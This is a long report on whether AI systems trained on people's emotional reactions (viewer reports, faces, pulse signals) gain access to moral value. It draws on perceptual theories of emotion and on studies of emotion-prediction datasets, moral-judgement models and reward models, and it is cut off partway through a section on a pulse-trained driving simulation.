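# Whether AI trained on human emotional reactions gains access to moral value

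## The question and the theory of emotion behind it

Many philosophers hold that people learn about value through their emotions. On this view, people notice danger through fear and wrongdoing through indignation, much as they notice colour through sight. Developers can train an AI system on reaction data, which are records of what people felt, such as their own reports, their facial expressions, or bodily signals like heart rate. If such a system has no feelings of its own but makes moral judgements, it is unclear whether it has gained some access to value through other people's emotions or has only learned about people.

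This report uses one invented example throughout, with numbers chosen only to make the split in reactions clear. Thirteen people watch a clip in which a man's friends mock him. Ten are amused, and three feel pain on his behalf. A system trained on reactions of this kind outputs the verdict that the mockery is wrong. The majority reaction would have suggested a verdict of harmless fun, so the system's verdict looks like a departure, meaning a moral verdict that differs from the one implied by the human reactions the system learned from. Someone who has to act on the verdict, such as a moderator deciding whether to take the clip down, needs to know what it is based on.

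### The perceptual theory

The idea that AI trained on human emotional reactions might gain access to value is appealing mostly because of the perceptual theory of emotion. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, argues that emotions are perceptual experiences of evaluative properties, such as being dangerous, disgusting or admirable. Kurth, Crosby and Basse, in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*, illustrate her theory with the example of meat full of maggots. On her theory, to feel disgust at the meat is literally to perceive it as disgusting. Tappolet calls emotions "perceptual experiences" rather than perceptions because they can be mistaken. A person can perceive that a cat is grey only if it is grey, but can have a visual experience of a grey cat as black. In the same way, a person can experience a harmless thing as fearsome.

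Tappolet's main argument is an analogy between emotion and perception. There is something it is like to be afraid, as there is something it is like to see blue. Neither state is under direct control, so no one can simply decide to feel fear or to see snow as orange. Things in the world usually cause both. Both can also be correct or incorrect, which is why people criticise a fear of innocuous spiders. Both vary in fine degrees with differences in their objects. Tappolet borrows an example from the philosopher C. D. Broad, for whom intense fear might suit a furious bull but hardly a mildly irritated cow.

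Emotions and sensory experiences can also persist despite contrary beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. A zoo visitor may still fear a tiger she knows is behind solid bars, and one of the ten amused viewers might think the mockery cruel but still find herself laughing. According to Tappolet, this is possible because emotions represent their objects without using concepts. A sparrow can fear a cat without having a concept of the fearsome. In *Emotions Inside Out*, Tappolet adds that people probably acquire evaluative concepts by feeling the matching emotions, as they acquire the concept of red by seeing red things.

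Emotion differs considerably from sense perception, and Tappolet lists many of the differences. There is no sense organ for value, emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, and mood and culture shape them far more than they shape eyesight. She replies that some of these differences are smaller than they first appear and that a suitably broad notion of perception can accommodate the rest. Whiting, in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, objects that every perception has a modality, a particular way of perceiving its object, and that neither the five senses nor feeling itself provides one for value. Yip, in *Honing the Haptics of the Heart*, defends the theory against two further objections, that an emotion feels like a response to something and that people assess emotions, unlike sights and sounds, as rational or irrational. Another objection is that emotions depend on earlier mental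 states, such as seeing the dog before fearing it.

Rival theories also link emotion to value, but they describe the link differently. Judgement theorists hold that being angry with someone is judging that the person has wronged you. Tappolet objects that sparrows make no such judgements, and that someone who fears a tiny spider while thinking it harmless is less confused than someone who holds two contradictory beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, attitudinal theorists identify an emotion with a felt readiness to act. On this view, fearing a dog is feeling your body ready to lessen the dog's impact, and this readiness is itself a way of taking the dog to be dangerous.

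A third group of theories holds that people grasp something's value before they respond to it emotionally. Müller (2021) describes the classical version, on which a person who fears a recession is first aware of it as dangerous, and Massin defends a "reactive theory" of emotions as an alternative to the other three. If such views are right, the three pained viewers registered that something bad was happening to the man before they felt pain. Reaction data would then record an effect of their access to value rather than the access itself.

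### Fitting emotions and misfires

All these theorists need a way to say when an emotion is correct. Hutton offers one in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*. Every emotion has a target, the thing it is about, and every type of emotion corresponds to one evaluative property. An emotion is fitting if and only if its target has that property. Admiration is fitting if its target is excellent, indignation if the deed is wrongful, and guilt if the deed is wrong and the person who feels guilty is to blame for it. An unfitting emotion, such as fear of a harmless spider, is a misfire.

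Fittingness is narrower than appropriateness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), following the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, gives the example of a colleague who wins a promotion you wanted. Envy may be fitting, because the colleague has something desirable that you lack, even if it is mean or imprudent to feel it. You can also have a strong reason to feel an emotion that isn't fitting. If a demon threatens to smite you unless you admire it, the threat gives you such a reason but doesn't make the demon any more admirable.

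Under these definitions, the two groups in the mockery case do not contradict each other. Amusement corresponds to being funny, and Hutton suggests it as an example of an aesthetic emotion, one whose property lies outside ethics. The ten amused viewers may therefore be right that the friends are funny, whether or not the friends are doing wrong. The pain of the other three most naturally corresponds to something bad happening to the man. If their pain is fitting, he is being hurt, but people can be hurt without being wronged, as when a dentist treats them. Indignation is the emotion that corresponds to wrongness, and no one in the case felt it. The split of ten to three is therefore not a vote on a single question. The verdict departs from the majority only if amusement is read as approval, and that reading is open to doubt. The verdict also goes beyond what the minority felt, since "they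 are wronging him" is a stronger claim than "he is being hurt".

Hutton thinks that misfires are common, partly because people absorb patterns of feeling from the morally flawed societies they grow up in. Someone from a homophobic society, for example, may feel indignant at a gay couple's public affection. Irrelevant things also influence emotions. A bad day, a hangover, an irritating sound or a foul smell can tip a person into indignation at an innocent remark, though Hutton treats the experimental evidence for such effects as provisional because so many results in social psychology have failed to replicate. A clash with one's considered judgement does not prove that an emotion has misfired. In Tappolet's example, a person walking down a street at night judges that there is nothing to fear but is afraid anyway, and the fear may be correct rather than the judgement.

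### How a feeling could justify a moral belief

Tappolet moves from the claim that emotions represent value to the claim that they can justify beliefs about value. Someone who sees blue poppies is justified in believing that they are blue, without inferring this from a premise about her own visual experience. Similarly, someone who feels fear of a dog has a prima facie justification for believing that the dog is fearsome, which holds unless something counts against it. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can accept that emotions are a kind of perceptual experience and still doubt that they justify beliefs, because the ways they differ from sight and hearing may be the ones that matter for justification.

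Milona (2016), in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, defends the claim that all substantive knowledge of value depends on emotion as empirical knowledge depends on perception. Substantive knowledge of value is everything people know about what is good or bad, right or wrong, apart from conceptual truths. The claim does not require emotions to literally be perceptions. In an example from the philosopher Sabine Döring, a person sees a caretaker punish a toddler harshly and feels indignation, and as part of that feeling, the punishment seems unjust to her.

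One objection Milona answers comes from the philosopher András Szigeti. People sometimes overrule their emotions, as when a roller coaster rider feels terror despite knowing the ride is safe, so Szigeti concludes that emotions cannot be the final authority on value. Milona replies that the same argument would wrongly rule out perception as the final authority on empirical matters. People overrule their eyes in the Müller-Lyer illusion, but they do so by relying on other perceptions. Similarly, a defender of emotion can hold that the beliefs people use to correct a stray feeling rest on other feelings. This reply seems to me free of special pleading, but the defender still has to show that those other feelings are sound.

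[Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read "The reply involves no special pleading, though it leaves the defender with a debt: those other feelings have to be sound."]

Hutton takes up that problem. If people believed everything their emotions presented to them, they would form many false beliefs, and such an unreliable habit could not yield knowledge. Hutton's solution is that people can filter their emotions. In a hypothetical case, someone has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 are fitting and 200 are misfires. Two hundred of the 1,000 come with a negative feeling about the emotion itself, such as embarrassment at one's own indignation, and 160 of those 200 are misfires. If she withholds belief whenever she has such a feeling, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones. Her beliefs are then 95% reliable, though her emotions are only 80% reliable. The method works only if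 the warning feelings accompany misfires more often than fitting emotions. It also depends on information that reaction data can easily lack. If some of the ten viewers were embarrassed by their own laughter, a record that lists only "amused" omits that embarrassment.

An emotion may also lead someone to a new moral belief. Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, discusses George Orwell's account of a hanging, in which Orwell watches the condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle and sees, for the first time, the wrongness of cutting a life short. Orwell had no prior moral belief that could explain this experience. Hutton proposes that an emotion shaped what Orwell saw, and that the emotion needed only non-moral information about the scene and a fitting response to it. Hutton offers this as a promising empirical hypothesis. If it is right, people's feelings can change before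 their stated opinions do, and reaction data might hold moral information missing from verdict data, the records of what people judged right, wrong, good or bad.

### Revealing value and constituting it

One claim about emotion and value is that emotions reveal value, as a thermometer reveals temperature. Another is that value consists in emotional responses, so without them there would be no value to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these easily confused claims as logically independent. Tappolet accepts the first and is a realist about value, holding that admiration is correct when its target is admirable, but that the correctness of the admiration is not what makes the target admirable. The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts the second, and holds that an action is wrong if some observer is disposed to disapprove of it. This version has a serious problem, because almost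 any action has both critics and admirers and would therefore be both wrong and right.

If emotions only reveal value, all thirteen viewers could be wrong about the mockery, and a system whose verdict differed from all of theirs could be right. Another view, which philosophers call response-dependence, holds that value consists in responses. The system's verdict would then be correct if it matched the right set of responses, but it is difficult to say whose responses count and under what conditions.

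### Three candidate answers

If a system trained on reaction data has any access to value, it is derivative access, meaning that the system is connected to value through people's responses to value. There are three candidate accounts of that connection.

The most ambitious possibility is that the system perceives value at second hand, through human emotions, much as someone watching a football match on live television sees the match through cameras. The system's internal states would then have to vary with what is good or bad in the clips, not just with what viewers will feel. If they did, its verdict on the mockery could be right even when most people disagreed, and the moderator would want to know how well the system had performed on other clips.

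Alternatively, the system may know about value through something like testimony. Colour-blind people can learn from others that an object is red, and a person incapable of awe can learn that something is sublime, without experiencing the quality themselves. On this account, the verdict is only as reliable as its human sources, and the moderator should ask who they were and why the system relied on some of them over others. The system might also not know why the mockery is wrong, and so be of little help with the next clip, in which the friends tease a man who enjoys it. The comparison with testimony is imperfect in one respect, because the three viewers who felt pain did not tell anyone anything.

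The last candidate is inference, in which the system treats feelings as evidence and reasons from them to a conclusion about value. Milona remarks in *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism* that, for those who ground knowledge of value in emotion, predicting how one would feel is at best a highly indirect route to that knowledge. That three people felt pain may support the claim that the man was hurt, but the conclusion that his friends acted wrongly also needs a premise such as "it is wrong to hurt someone for fun", which a tally of feelings does not contain. The moderator could at least ask for the premises and check them one by one. The same gap is much less troubling for the viewers themselves. A system that has only the reaction data can cite only their pain, but viewers asked why the mockery is bad would hardly cite it. They would point to the man's face or to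 what his friends said.

All three accounts hold only if human emotions give some access to value. Seneca and other Stoics thought that ordinary emotions confuse people about what is valuable. If they were right, a system trained on those emotions would inherit the confusion, and any correct verdict it gave would be due to luck or to something it had learned elsewhere. Szigeti himself takes a middle position, regarding emotions as heuristics, quick substitutes for slower assessment, which are often useful but sometimes badly wrong. A system could learn whatever correlation these heuristics have with value, but people would need some other way of knowing about value to tell when the heuristics had failed.

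## Finding out what the training data recorded

All three accounts of derivative access assume that human emotions shaped the system in some way. A moderator who receives the verdict that the mockery is wrong cannot assume this, because the system could have given the same verdict after training on records of laughter and pain, people's stated moral opinions, votes on which of two chatbot answers was better, or ordinary writing on the internet. Only the records of laughter and pain are reaction data. A system trained without reaction data cannot be perceiving value through viewers' emotions, though its verdict may still be right.

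The moderator therefore needs to know which responses were recorded, whose they were, and what the developers discarded before training. A developer who keeps only the most common label for each clip would store the mockery as "amusing". That would discard the responses of the three pained viewers, and nothing in the training would connect clips like this one with pain.

| Source | What it might hold about the mockery | What it would leave out |
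|---|---|---|
| Reaction data | Ten reports of amusement and three of pain | Whether anyone thought the friends were doing wrong |
| Verdict data | "It's wrong to mock a friend" | What the person judging felt, if anything |
| Preference comparisons | A rater's choice between two chatbot answers about the clip | The reason for the choice |
| General text | Stories, jokes and arguments about mockery | Who felt what, and about which event |

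### What viewers reported feeling

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a real dataset similar to the invented case. The dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy, contains 61,046 clips that last 14 seconds on average. The clips come from Instagram and from Reddit forums such as "funny", "HadToHurt" and "JusticeServed". About 13 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, watched each clip, picked the emotions it evoked in them from a list of 27, and rated the strength of each emotion from 1 to 10.

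The researchers kept the whole spread of answers, so recording the mockery clip this way would preserve the minority response. They also measured how mixed the responses to each clip were with the formula exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each emotion's share of the responses. The result is roughly the number of emotions a clip evokes, and a ten-to-three split gives about 1.7. A moderator could use this measure to find clips that divide viewers.

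The procedure still shaped what the workers could report. The researchers removed the sound so that viewers would respond to events rather than music. Without the friends' words, viewers might not be able to tell mockery from banter. The instructions also said that most internet videos are somewhat amusing, so anyone who picked "amusement" had to pick another emotion too. The ten amused viewers would each have had to name a second emotion, even if they felt only amusement.

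The list of emotions comes from the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner. It includes empathic pain and awkwardness but not guilt, contempt or indignation. The closest emotion on it to indignation is anger, which the instructions define as a response to something you think is "bad and unfair". A worker who chose anger was therefore reporting a moral opinion as well as a feeling, so even this dataset contains a small amount of verdict data.

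About 400 workers, most of them in the United States, worked on this dataset and its companion. All had passed a qualification test, in which one question required them to identify what a person might feel on seeing someone stub a toe. The correct answer was empathic pain. The test was meant to check attention, but it may also have screened out people with unusual reactions. Mazeika and colleagues warn that the annotations do not represent feelings across cultures, and they discourage using them in deployed systems.

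The researchers counted a model's answer as correct if the emotion it ranked highest was among the three strongest in the viewers' responses. Random guessing would score 11.1% and always answering "amusement" would score 35.7%, while the best model scored 68.9%. Amusement and empathic pain could both be in the top three for the mockery clip, in which case a model would get full credit for either answer. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell when a joke is hurting someone.

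### What viewers found pleasant

The companion dataset, Video to Valence, contains 26,670 of the same clips. The workers compared clips in pairs, with instructions to choose the one other workers would find more pleasant and to fall back on their own view if uncertain. Much of this dataset therefore consists of predictions of other people's reactions.

Up to nine workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least eight agreed. They stopped after six answers if the workers had already disagreed a lot. Suppose they had paired the mockery clip with a dull clip of traffic, and the workers had split in the same proportion as the thirteen viewers. About seven of the nine would have chosen the same clip, one short of the threshold, so the researchers would have discarded the pair. This filter gives a model clean examples to learn from, but it removes cases where people's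 reactions conflict.

The training method is worth seeing in detail, because developers of chatbots use the same one. The model gives each clip x a score f(x). For a pair in which people ranked clip j as more pleasant than clip i, training reduces the following loss:

L = −log σ(f(x_j) − f(x_i)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that j is the more pleasant clip. If the model scores j one point above i, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores j one point below i, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss, so its scores come to follow people's rankings.

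The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the result. This means no score marks the point where a clip becomes bad, let alone where the conduct in it becomes wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested how well the emotion reports for two clips predicted which one people would rank as more pleasant. A simple statistical model using only reports of joy was right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. One likely reason is that many pairs, such as two frightening clips, hardly differ in joy. With all 27 emotions, accuracy rose to 89.6%. A detailed record of feelings holds far more information than a single measure of happiness.

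That result covers only pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and it concerns pleasantness, which can differ from moral value. Many people would find a clip of firefighters pulling a child from a wreck less pleasant than a clip of friends making fun of someone. The researchers connect the two through a philosophical premise that they brought to the data. They describe pleasure as the least contentious intrinsic good, meaning the thing that people most readily accept as good for its own sake.

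Video models that used the clips without the emotion reports ranked up to 86.7% of pairs correctly. The best model ranked only 63.4% correctly if the researchers had not first trained it to recognise human actions on a separate dataset, so most of its success above chance depended on earlier training that did not involve feelings. Adding the emotion reports from Video Cognitive Empathy to its training made almost no difference.

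### Recorded faces and machine-made labels

Some researchers record faces or bodily signals instead of asking people what they feel. One group trained a simulated driving system on human pulse signals. Such records aren't limited to a fixed list of emotions, but people can still perform for the camera. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues filmed 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum as they taught a computer-controlled character to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would help train the character, but only key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult.

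Visitors who thought their faces counted tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made it easier to predict from a face whether the visitor was pressing the key for approval or disapproval. A recorded smile may therefore be a deliberate signal to the machine rather than a sign of pleasure. The study also gives a moderator reason to check the training procedure itself, since what researchers tell participants about it may not be true.

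More recently, AI models have begun to supply the labels. In *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) split 15,087 clips from Video Cognitive Empathy into 36,908 segments. For each segment, a model chose the viewer's emotion from the three most prominent in the original human responses to the clip, and two other models checked its work. This procedure can erase a minority reaction. Suppose five of the ten amused viewers gave "interest" as their required extra emotion and the other five gave "surprise". If all the ratings were equally strong, pain would come fourth, and the labelling model could not choose it.

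Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PI-MLLM*, built a dataset of 12,000 "oddly satisfying" clips, such as slicing and pouring, in which AI models wrote all the viewer-emotion labels. Five people then labelled a sample of 100 clips. Their agreement with the models averaged between 0.67 and 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for videos of this kind, but it gives little assurance about clips that divide people. A system trained on such labels learns what other models predicted people would feel, which is one step further from anyone's actual response.

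### How well models predict feelings

Models have improved at predicting viewers' reactions, though unevenly. *StimuVAR* (2024) describes a model that scored 73.5% on the top-three test for the Video Cognitive Empathy dataset after training on it. General video chatbots of the time, without that training, scored between 21% and 39%. The trained model was right 48.3% of the time on the stricter test of naming the single strongest emotion.

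Newer general-purpose models do well on still images without special training. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on three image collections that psychologists use to evoke emotions. The best score was 84%, by Gemini 3 Flash on a collection with six possible emotions. The models' ratings of how strongly an average person would feel each emotion also followed human ratings closely, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82.

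Anger and surprise were the hardest emotions to predict. Gemini 3 Flash scored zero for anger on both photograph collections, but these scores are unreliable because anger was the top emotion for only 22 images in one collection and 7 in the other. A real weakness in predicting anger would still matter for moral verdicts, because anger is the closest emotion on these lists to indignation. Giving two of the models a rater's age, sex, country and mood made little consistent difference, so the predictions describe a typical viewer better than any particular one.

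Mistakes about social situations are more relevant to the mockery case. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with people who had rated their own emotions while watching 550 clips. For individual clips, the model's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.374, slightly above the 0.313 between two groups of people. Each group had only two raters per emotion, so noise probably lowered the human figure. In the overall pattern of similarities among all the clips, the human groups matched each other much better (0.859) than the model matched them (0.558).

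The model did best when a single frame was enough to show what people would feel, as with a kitten or a needle going into skin. It did badly on a clip of a man who kisses a pregnant woman and then shoves her repeatedly against a wall. Viewers reported negative emotions, but the model predicted "romantic" and "sexy". In another clip, a player offers a teammate a high five and the teammate ignores him. Viewers felt awkward, but the model predicted interest and admiration. Its predictions for a clip about a child bullied at school were also among its worst. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with stronger ones, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do now.

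### From feelings to a verdict

Suppose a reaction predictor, a model trained to output the feelings people would have, gets the mockery clip exactly right with "amusement 77%, empathic pain 23%". This output is a forecast about viewers and contains no moral verdict. To get one, someone has to add a rule for deriving verdicts from feelings.

*Teaching Drones on the Fly* (Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel, 2022) gives a clear example of such a rule, though the study was about teaching a simulated drone which object to find and did not concern morality. Software estimated the probability of each emotion from the user's face. The researchers gave each emotion a weight: +3 for happy, +1 for surprise, 0 for neutral, −2 for disgust and fear, and −3 for anger and sadness. They multiplied each probability by its weight and added the results to get the drone's reward. In 57% of the training sessions, the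 drone learned all three commands the user wanted to teach it.

A developer could borrow this rule and treat a positive total as approval. If amusement counts as happiness and empathic pain as sadness, the mockery clip would score (10 × 3 − 3 × 3) / 13, or about +1.6, and the developer would class it as harmless fun.

Another developer might think that an audience's enjoyment cannot make up for a victim's suffering. She could classify an act as wrong if at least a fifth of viewers feel pain on behalf of the person it affects. Three of the thirteen viewers, or 23%, felt such pain, so she would classify the mockery as wrong.

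Both rules are plausible, and both developers have the same data. Even under the weighted sum, the verdict would reverse if pain counted more than three and a third times as much as amusement. The developers can't determine how much pain should count from a record of who felt what.

Each rule also gives bad results in other cases. Adding up feelings would make almost any cruelty acceptable if it entertained enough people. The one-fifth rule would classify a dentist's work as wrong if enough viewers winced for the patient.

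A defender of the perceptual theory might propose a less arbitrary rule. Since indignation presents its object as wrong, the system could call an act wrong whenever it evokes fitting indignation. This rule gives no verdict on the mockery, because no viewer felt indignation. In other cases, the system would need a way to tell fitting indignation from unfitting indignation, and a reaction predictor does not provide one.

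The rule a system uses affects what it means for a verdict to depart from the majority reaction. If the moderator's system used the one-fifth rule, its verdict would do so only because a developer had decided that a pained minority should prevail. The moderator should then assess the verdict as the developer's moral view, applied to a forecast of feelings.

Developers do not have to set the weights by hand. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the weights of their 27 emotions to people's rankings of pleasantness. To fit weights for wrongness in the same way, a developer would need clips that people had labelled right or wrong, so the missing rule would come from verdict data.

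### What people judged right and wrong

Some developers train AI directly on moral verdicts rather than on emotional reactions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi to predict people's moral judgements of everyday situations (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). They were inspired by the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for the patterns behind them.

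The training data consist of 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The rest come from short stories about moral and immoral actions, simple moral scenarios, and online posts that people had checked for offensive implications.

The total is higher than the number of separate judgements behind the data. The researchers reversed many of the rules with a partly automatic method, so the example above also produced "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". They also made more items by combining actions with different contexts. When a source said only that something was good or bad, they took the wording of the verdict from a list they had written.

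Delphi classifies an action as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". Context can change its answer. It outputs "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On items held out from training, its answers matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 79.5% without seeing any examples. For two-way scoring, the researchers merged "good" with "discretionary", so Delphi did not have to distinguish admirable actions from permissible ones.

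The held-out items came from the same four datasets, so the 92.8% measures how well Delphi predicts the opinions of one group of people, mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues relied on whatever demographic details the earlier papers gave because they had no direct access to the original annotators.

Nobody recorded what Delphi's annotators felt. An annotator who judged it rude to ignore a friend's phone call may have felt irritated, or may have been repeating something a parent once said. Delphi therefore has access to value through emotion only if the annotators' judgements were based on emotion. Milona's view implies that they were, at least where the annotators had knowledge of value.

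If that is right, verdicts have one advantage over raw reactions, because people can discount a feeling they distrust before they state a judgement, as in Hutton's account of how people filter their emotions. But verdicts would leave out a feeling like Orwell's at the hanging, which came before any moral belief.

Verdict data also change which outputs would be surprising. Most of Delphi's annotators would probably have called "mocking a friend in front of others" wrong, including some who would have laughed at a clip of it. If a system trained on their answers condemned the mockery, it would be repeating the majority opinion, whereas the same verdict looks like a departure from reaction data.

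### Which answers people preferred

Chatbot developers rely heavily on preference comparisons. They show a rater two answers to the same question and record which one the rater prefers. They then train a reward model on these preferences, typically with the same ranking loss as Video to Valence, to give each answer a score. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores.

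Feelings and moral judgments may both influence a preference, but a preference is distinct from either. A rater who prefers the answer "the friends are being cruel" to "it's just banter" may agree with it, or may only find it clearer or more serious in tone. The reward model receives only her choice, so it cannot distinguish these reasons unless other comparisons happen to separate them. Like the pleasantness scores, its scores rank answers without marking any of them as acceptable.

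It also matters who the raters were. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the answers that reward models scored highly on social, economic and political questions with the opinions of different demographic groups. The models consistently favoured the opinions of some groups over those of others. However, how well the scores matched people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. A moderator would therefore learn more from knowing which reward model a developer used than from a general assurance that "human preferences" guided the training.

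### What people wrote

Before any of this specialised training, a language model learns from a huge amount of text, including confessions, insults, novels, sermons and moral philosophy. This text contains descriptions of feelings, moral verdicts and arguments that connect them, but it seldom records who felt what in response to which event. It also overrepresents people who write a lot, and what they write about their feelings may be exaggerated or made up.

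*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the emotional and moral tone of text from 36 language models with that of Twitter messages from liberals and conservatives in the United States. The models differed from both groups by more than the groups differed from each other. The models leaned liberal, even when the researchers steered them towards a particular ideology. The study compared the models with what people write on Twitter, which may be a poor guide to how they feel.

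Models also learn links between emotions and moral judgements that no developer specified. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that induced emotions in seven models and asked them to rate how acceptable various actions were. On situations from the Social Chemistry dataset, positive emotions raised the ratings by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative emotions lowered them by up to 1.15. The induced emotions reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements, and the effect was larger in less capable models.

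Remorse was an exception because it made actions more acceptable despite being a negative emotion, so the models' implicit rule is more complicated than a sum of good and bad feelings. The rule is also harder to inspect than Pollak and colleagues' list of weights, and a moderator has no reason to assume it is a good one.

Most current systems combine several of these sources. A developer might take a language model trained on general text, adjust it with a reward model, and then train it further on viewers' reactions to videos. If that system calls the mockery wrong, the three viewers' pained reactions may not have influenced the verdict. The model could have learned from thousands of novels and advice columns that humiliating a friend is cruel. The developer could test this by showing the same clip to the version of the model from before the video training. If that version gives the same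 verdict, the reaction data were not needed to produce it.

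## Testing whether the system detects value or predicts feelings

After establishing that viewers' reactions shaped the system, the moderator can test the most ambitious account of derivative access. On this account, the system detects value through human emotions, as someone watching television sees a match through cameras. The rival hypothesis is that the system only predicts what people will feel. Both hypotheses are consistent with sensible answers about ordinary clips, so the test has to use cases where they imply different answers.

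### The comparison with instruments

Instruments let people detect things their senses miss. A Geiger counter clicks faster near a stronger radioactive source, so someone holding it can locate the source. The counter is useful because its clicks depend reliably on the source, and it doesn't need to understand radiation for that. A system's outputs might depend on value in the same way.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict account of such connections in 1981. He held that a signal carries the information that something is true only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes it certain. Information in this sense passes along a chain. If a gauge carries information about the fuel in a tank, and a warning light carries information about the gauge, then the light carries information about the fuel. Likewise, if indignation carried information about wrongdoing, and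 a system's output carried information about indignation, the output would carry information about wrongdoing.

Human emotions fall short of this standard. In Hutton's hypothetical case, one in five moral emotions was a misfire. A defender of second-hand perception can ask only that the output make a conclusion about value more probable, but the system's errors then compound the person's. Suppose that in 80% of cases a person feels indignation if and only if it is fitting, and that a system predicts whether the person feels indignation with 80% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the output matches the moral facts when the person and the system are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

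Collecting many reactions can more than make up for this loss. If thirteen viewers each respond correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority responds correctly 99.3% of the time. A system that predicted the majority's response well could be a better guide to wrongdoing than any one viewer's feelings. This is the strongest reason to compare the system to an instrument, but it depends on the errors being independent.

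Another philosopher, Kendall Walton, argued in 1984 that people literally see things through photographs, though not through drawings. An explorer who hallucinates a dinosaur in the jungle will sketch a dinosaur, but her camera will record only trees, because the photograph does not depend on what she believes is there. Verdict data resemble sketches because annotators record what they believe. Reaction data are closer to photographs if Tappolet is right that emotions can persist despite contrary beliefs. For example, a viewer who disapproves of the mockery may still laugh, and the researchers will record amusement.

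The comparison has a limit, however. A person looking at a photograph sees the scene, but the camera does not, so by analogy the moderator, rather than the system, would perceive value. But the moderator receives only a sentence such as "the mockery is wrong", and Walton denied that people see a scene by reading a description of it, even a machine-generated one. At best, then, the system is a detector like the Geiger counter. A reliable detector would be useful whether or not anything without feelings can grasp value.

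### A network trained on drivers' pulses

Pulse recordings capture reactions more directly than questionnaires do, because people can hardly adjust their pulse to suit their opinions. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used such recordings to train a simulated car. Its methods are now dated, but the study allows a check that is unavailable in moral cases.

Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a car through a virtual maze of walls and ramps, with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled, afraid or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs, which shrinks the pulse wave in the finger. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

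The researchers trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view of the maze. On footage held out from training, its typical error for each driver was between 0.10 and 0.19, compared with 0.31 to 0.37 for random guesses. The network predicted the smallest waves, and so the most stress, when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

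The car then learned to drive by trial and error, repeating the actions that earned it the most reward. McDuff and Kapoor calculated the reward as follows:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, such as the car's speed, and r̃ is the network's prediction of the pulse wave. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. A large wave indicates a calm driver, so the reward is higher in situations where the driver would have been relaxed. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the car can take a bend quickly (r = 0.8, r̃ = 0.3) or slowly (r = 0.4, r̃ = 0.7). These invented values give a reward of 0.425 for the fast turn and 0.625 for the slow one, so the car would learn to slow down.

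The three tasks were keeping up speed, travelling far from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the attempt and brought a reward of −10. On all three tasks, the car learned faster from a suitable mixture of the two rewards than from either one alone, and it generally went longer without crashing than with the task reward alone. When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. In another version of the speed task, the researchers began with the pulse reward alone and cut its weight to 1/N by the Nth attempt. The car learned early not to crash, and its attempts lasted longer than with λ fixed at 0.25.

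All these results come from the network trained on a single driver, whose pulse was the hardest of the four to predict. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results from the other networks.

To test whether the network had merely learned to measure the distance to the wall, McDuff and Kapoor also replaced its prediction with 1 − exp(−d), where d is the exact distance, and repeated the speed task. The car trained on pulse predictions earned more reward and lasted longer. They suggest that the network had picked up other aspects of driving in confined spaces, such as the risk of turning at high speed. This is the right kind of test because it compares the learned signal with something simpler that the network might have been tracking, but it rules out only one simple alternative. A formula that combined distance with speed and steering angle might have done as well as the pulse predictions.

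### Why collisions make the difference

The simulator registered collisions, so the researchers could check whether the pulse signal indicated danger without relying on anyone's feelings. If the drivers had tensed up at harmless shadows, the network would have learned to predict tension there, but the researchers could have seen that cars did not crash at shadows.

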